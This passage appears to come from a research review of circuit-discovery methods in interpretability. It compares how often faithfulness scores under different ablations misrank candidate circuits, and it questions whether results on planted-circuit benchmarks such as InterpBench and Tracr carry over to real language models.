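The table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method for the same task. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour. Faithfulness was scored by KL divergence on 100 prompts. Behaviour was measured on 100 new prompts, always under resample ablation. For most tasks, it is the share of answers that match the full model's, but for greater-than it is the share that are correct. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to edges.

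| Search method | Hand-built tasks, resample | Hand-built tasks, mean | Hand-built tasks, zero | InterpBench, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% |

The score under mean ablation is almost useless for choosing between EAP-IG's circuits on the hand-built tasks, since choosing at random would misrank at most 50% of pairs.

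However, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair was worse by an average of only 1.1 percentage points under resample ablation and 1.5 under mean ablation. The EAP-IG circuits for IOI matched the model on about 98% of new prompts. With 100 prompts, a figure of 98% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error in the behaviour measure could have put many close pairs in the wrong order.

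Ranking errors can be far more serious when the candidate circuits differ more. Among altered versions of the known greater-than circuit, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the preferred circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average. Under resample ablation, it misranked 4.4% of the same pairs, by an average of 1.2 points.

Resample ablation has an advantage in these comparisons because the behaviour measure also uses it. Part of the higher error under mean and zero ablation could reflect disagreement between kinds of ablation, and there is no independent standard for deciding which is right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them, so misranking shows only a failure to predict behaviour.

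The paper attributes the errors partly to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts. They restored the original activations on some of the connections that the circuits leave out and scored both circuits again. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

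This is good evidence that the replacements contributed, since the circuits stayed the same. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration can also turn a right ranking into a wrong one.

### From planted circuits to language models

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a worst-case check, reasoning that a method that can't find circuits in such simple networks won't find them in large language models. Even this inference is uncertain, because the very small gradients they found in their networks may have handicapped gradient-based methods. Training the networks to perfect scores may have made the gradients that small.

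Success on planted circuits is even weaker evidence. Under resample ablation, EAP-IG's circuits had the lowest misranking rate on InterpBench and the highest on the hand-built tasks, and the reverse was true for Edge-SP. Ties explain part of this reversal. On seven of the ten InterpBench networks, every EAP-IG circuit matched the model on all test prompts, and two circuits with identical behaviour can't be misranked. With all four methods pooled, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the hand-built tasks. A tester who had calibrated the score on InterpBench's planted circuits would have expected about half the misranking rate found on the hand-built tasks.

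The planted networks also lack the redundancy that makes explanations hard to identify. InterpBench trains its networks so that swapping a circuit component's activation changes the output in a prescribed way, which means no other component is allowed to compensate. Most Tracr programs have almost no interaction between components. A test could therefore perform very well on both kinds of network and still fail on a network with backup heads.

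One remedy is to plant the redundancy too, by training networks with two copies of a step and checking whether the test finds both. Another is to add a known pathway to a real language model, as Liu and Chen did. The rest of the network is then realistic, but the tester knows the answer only for the added part. Liu and Chen's check for suspicious patches caught most planted pathways of one kind and almost none of another, so a power estimate from planted circuits holds only for the kind of mechanism planted.
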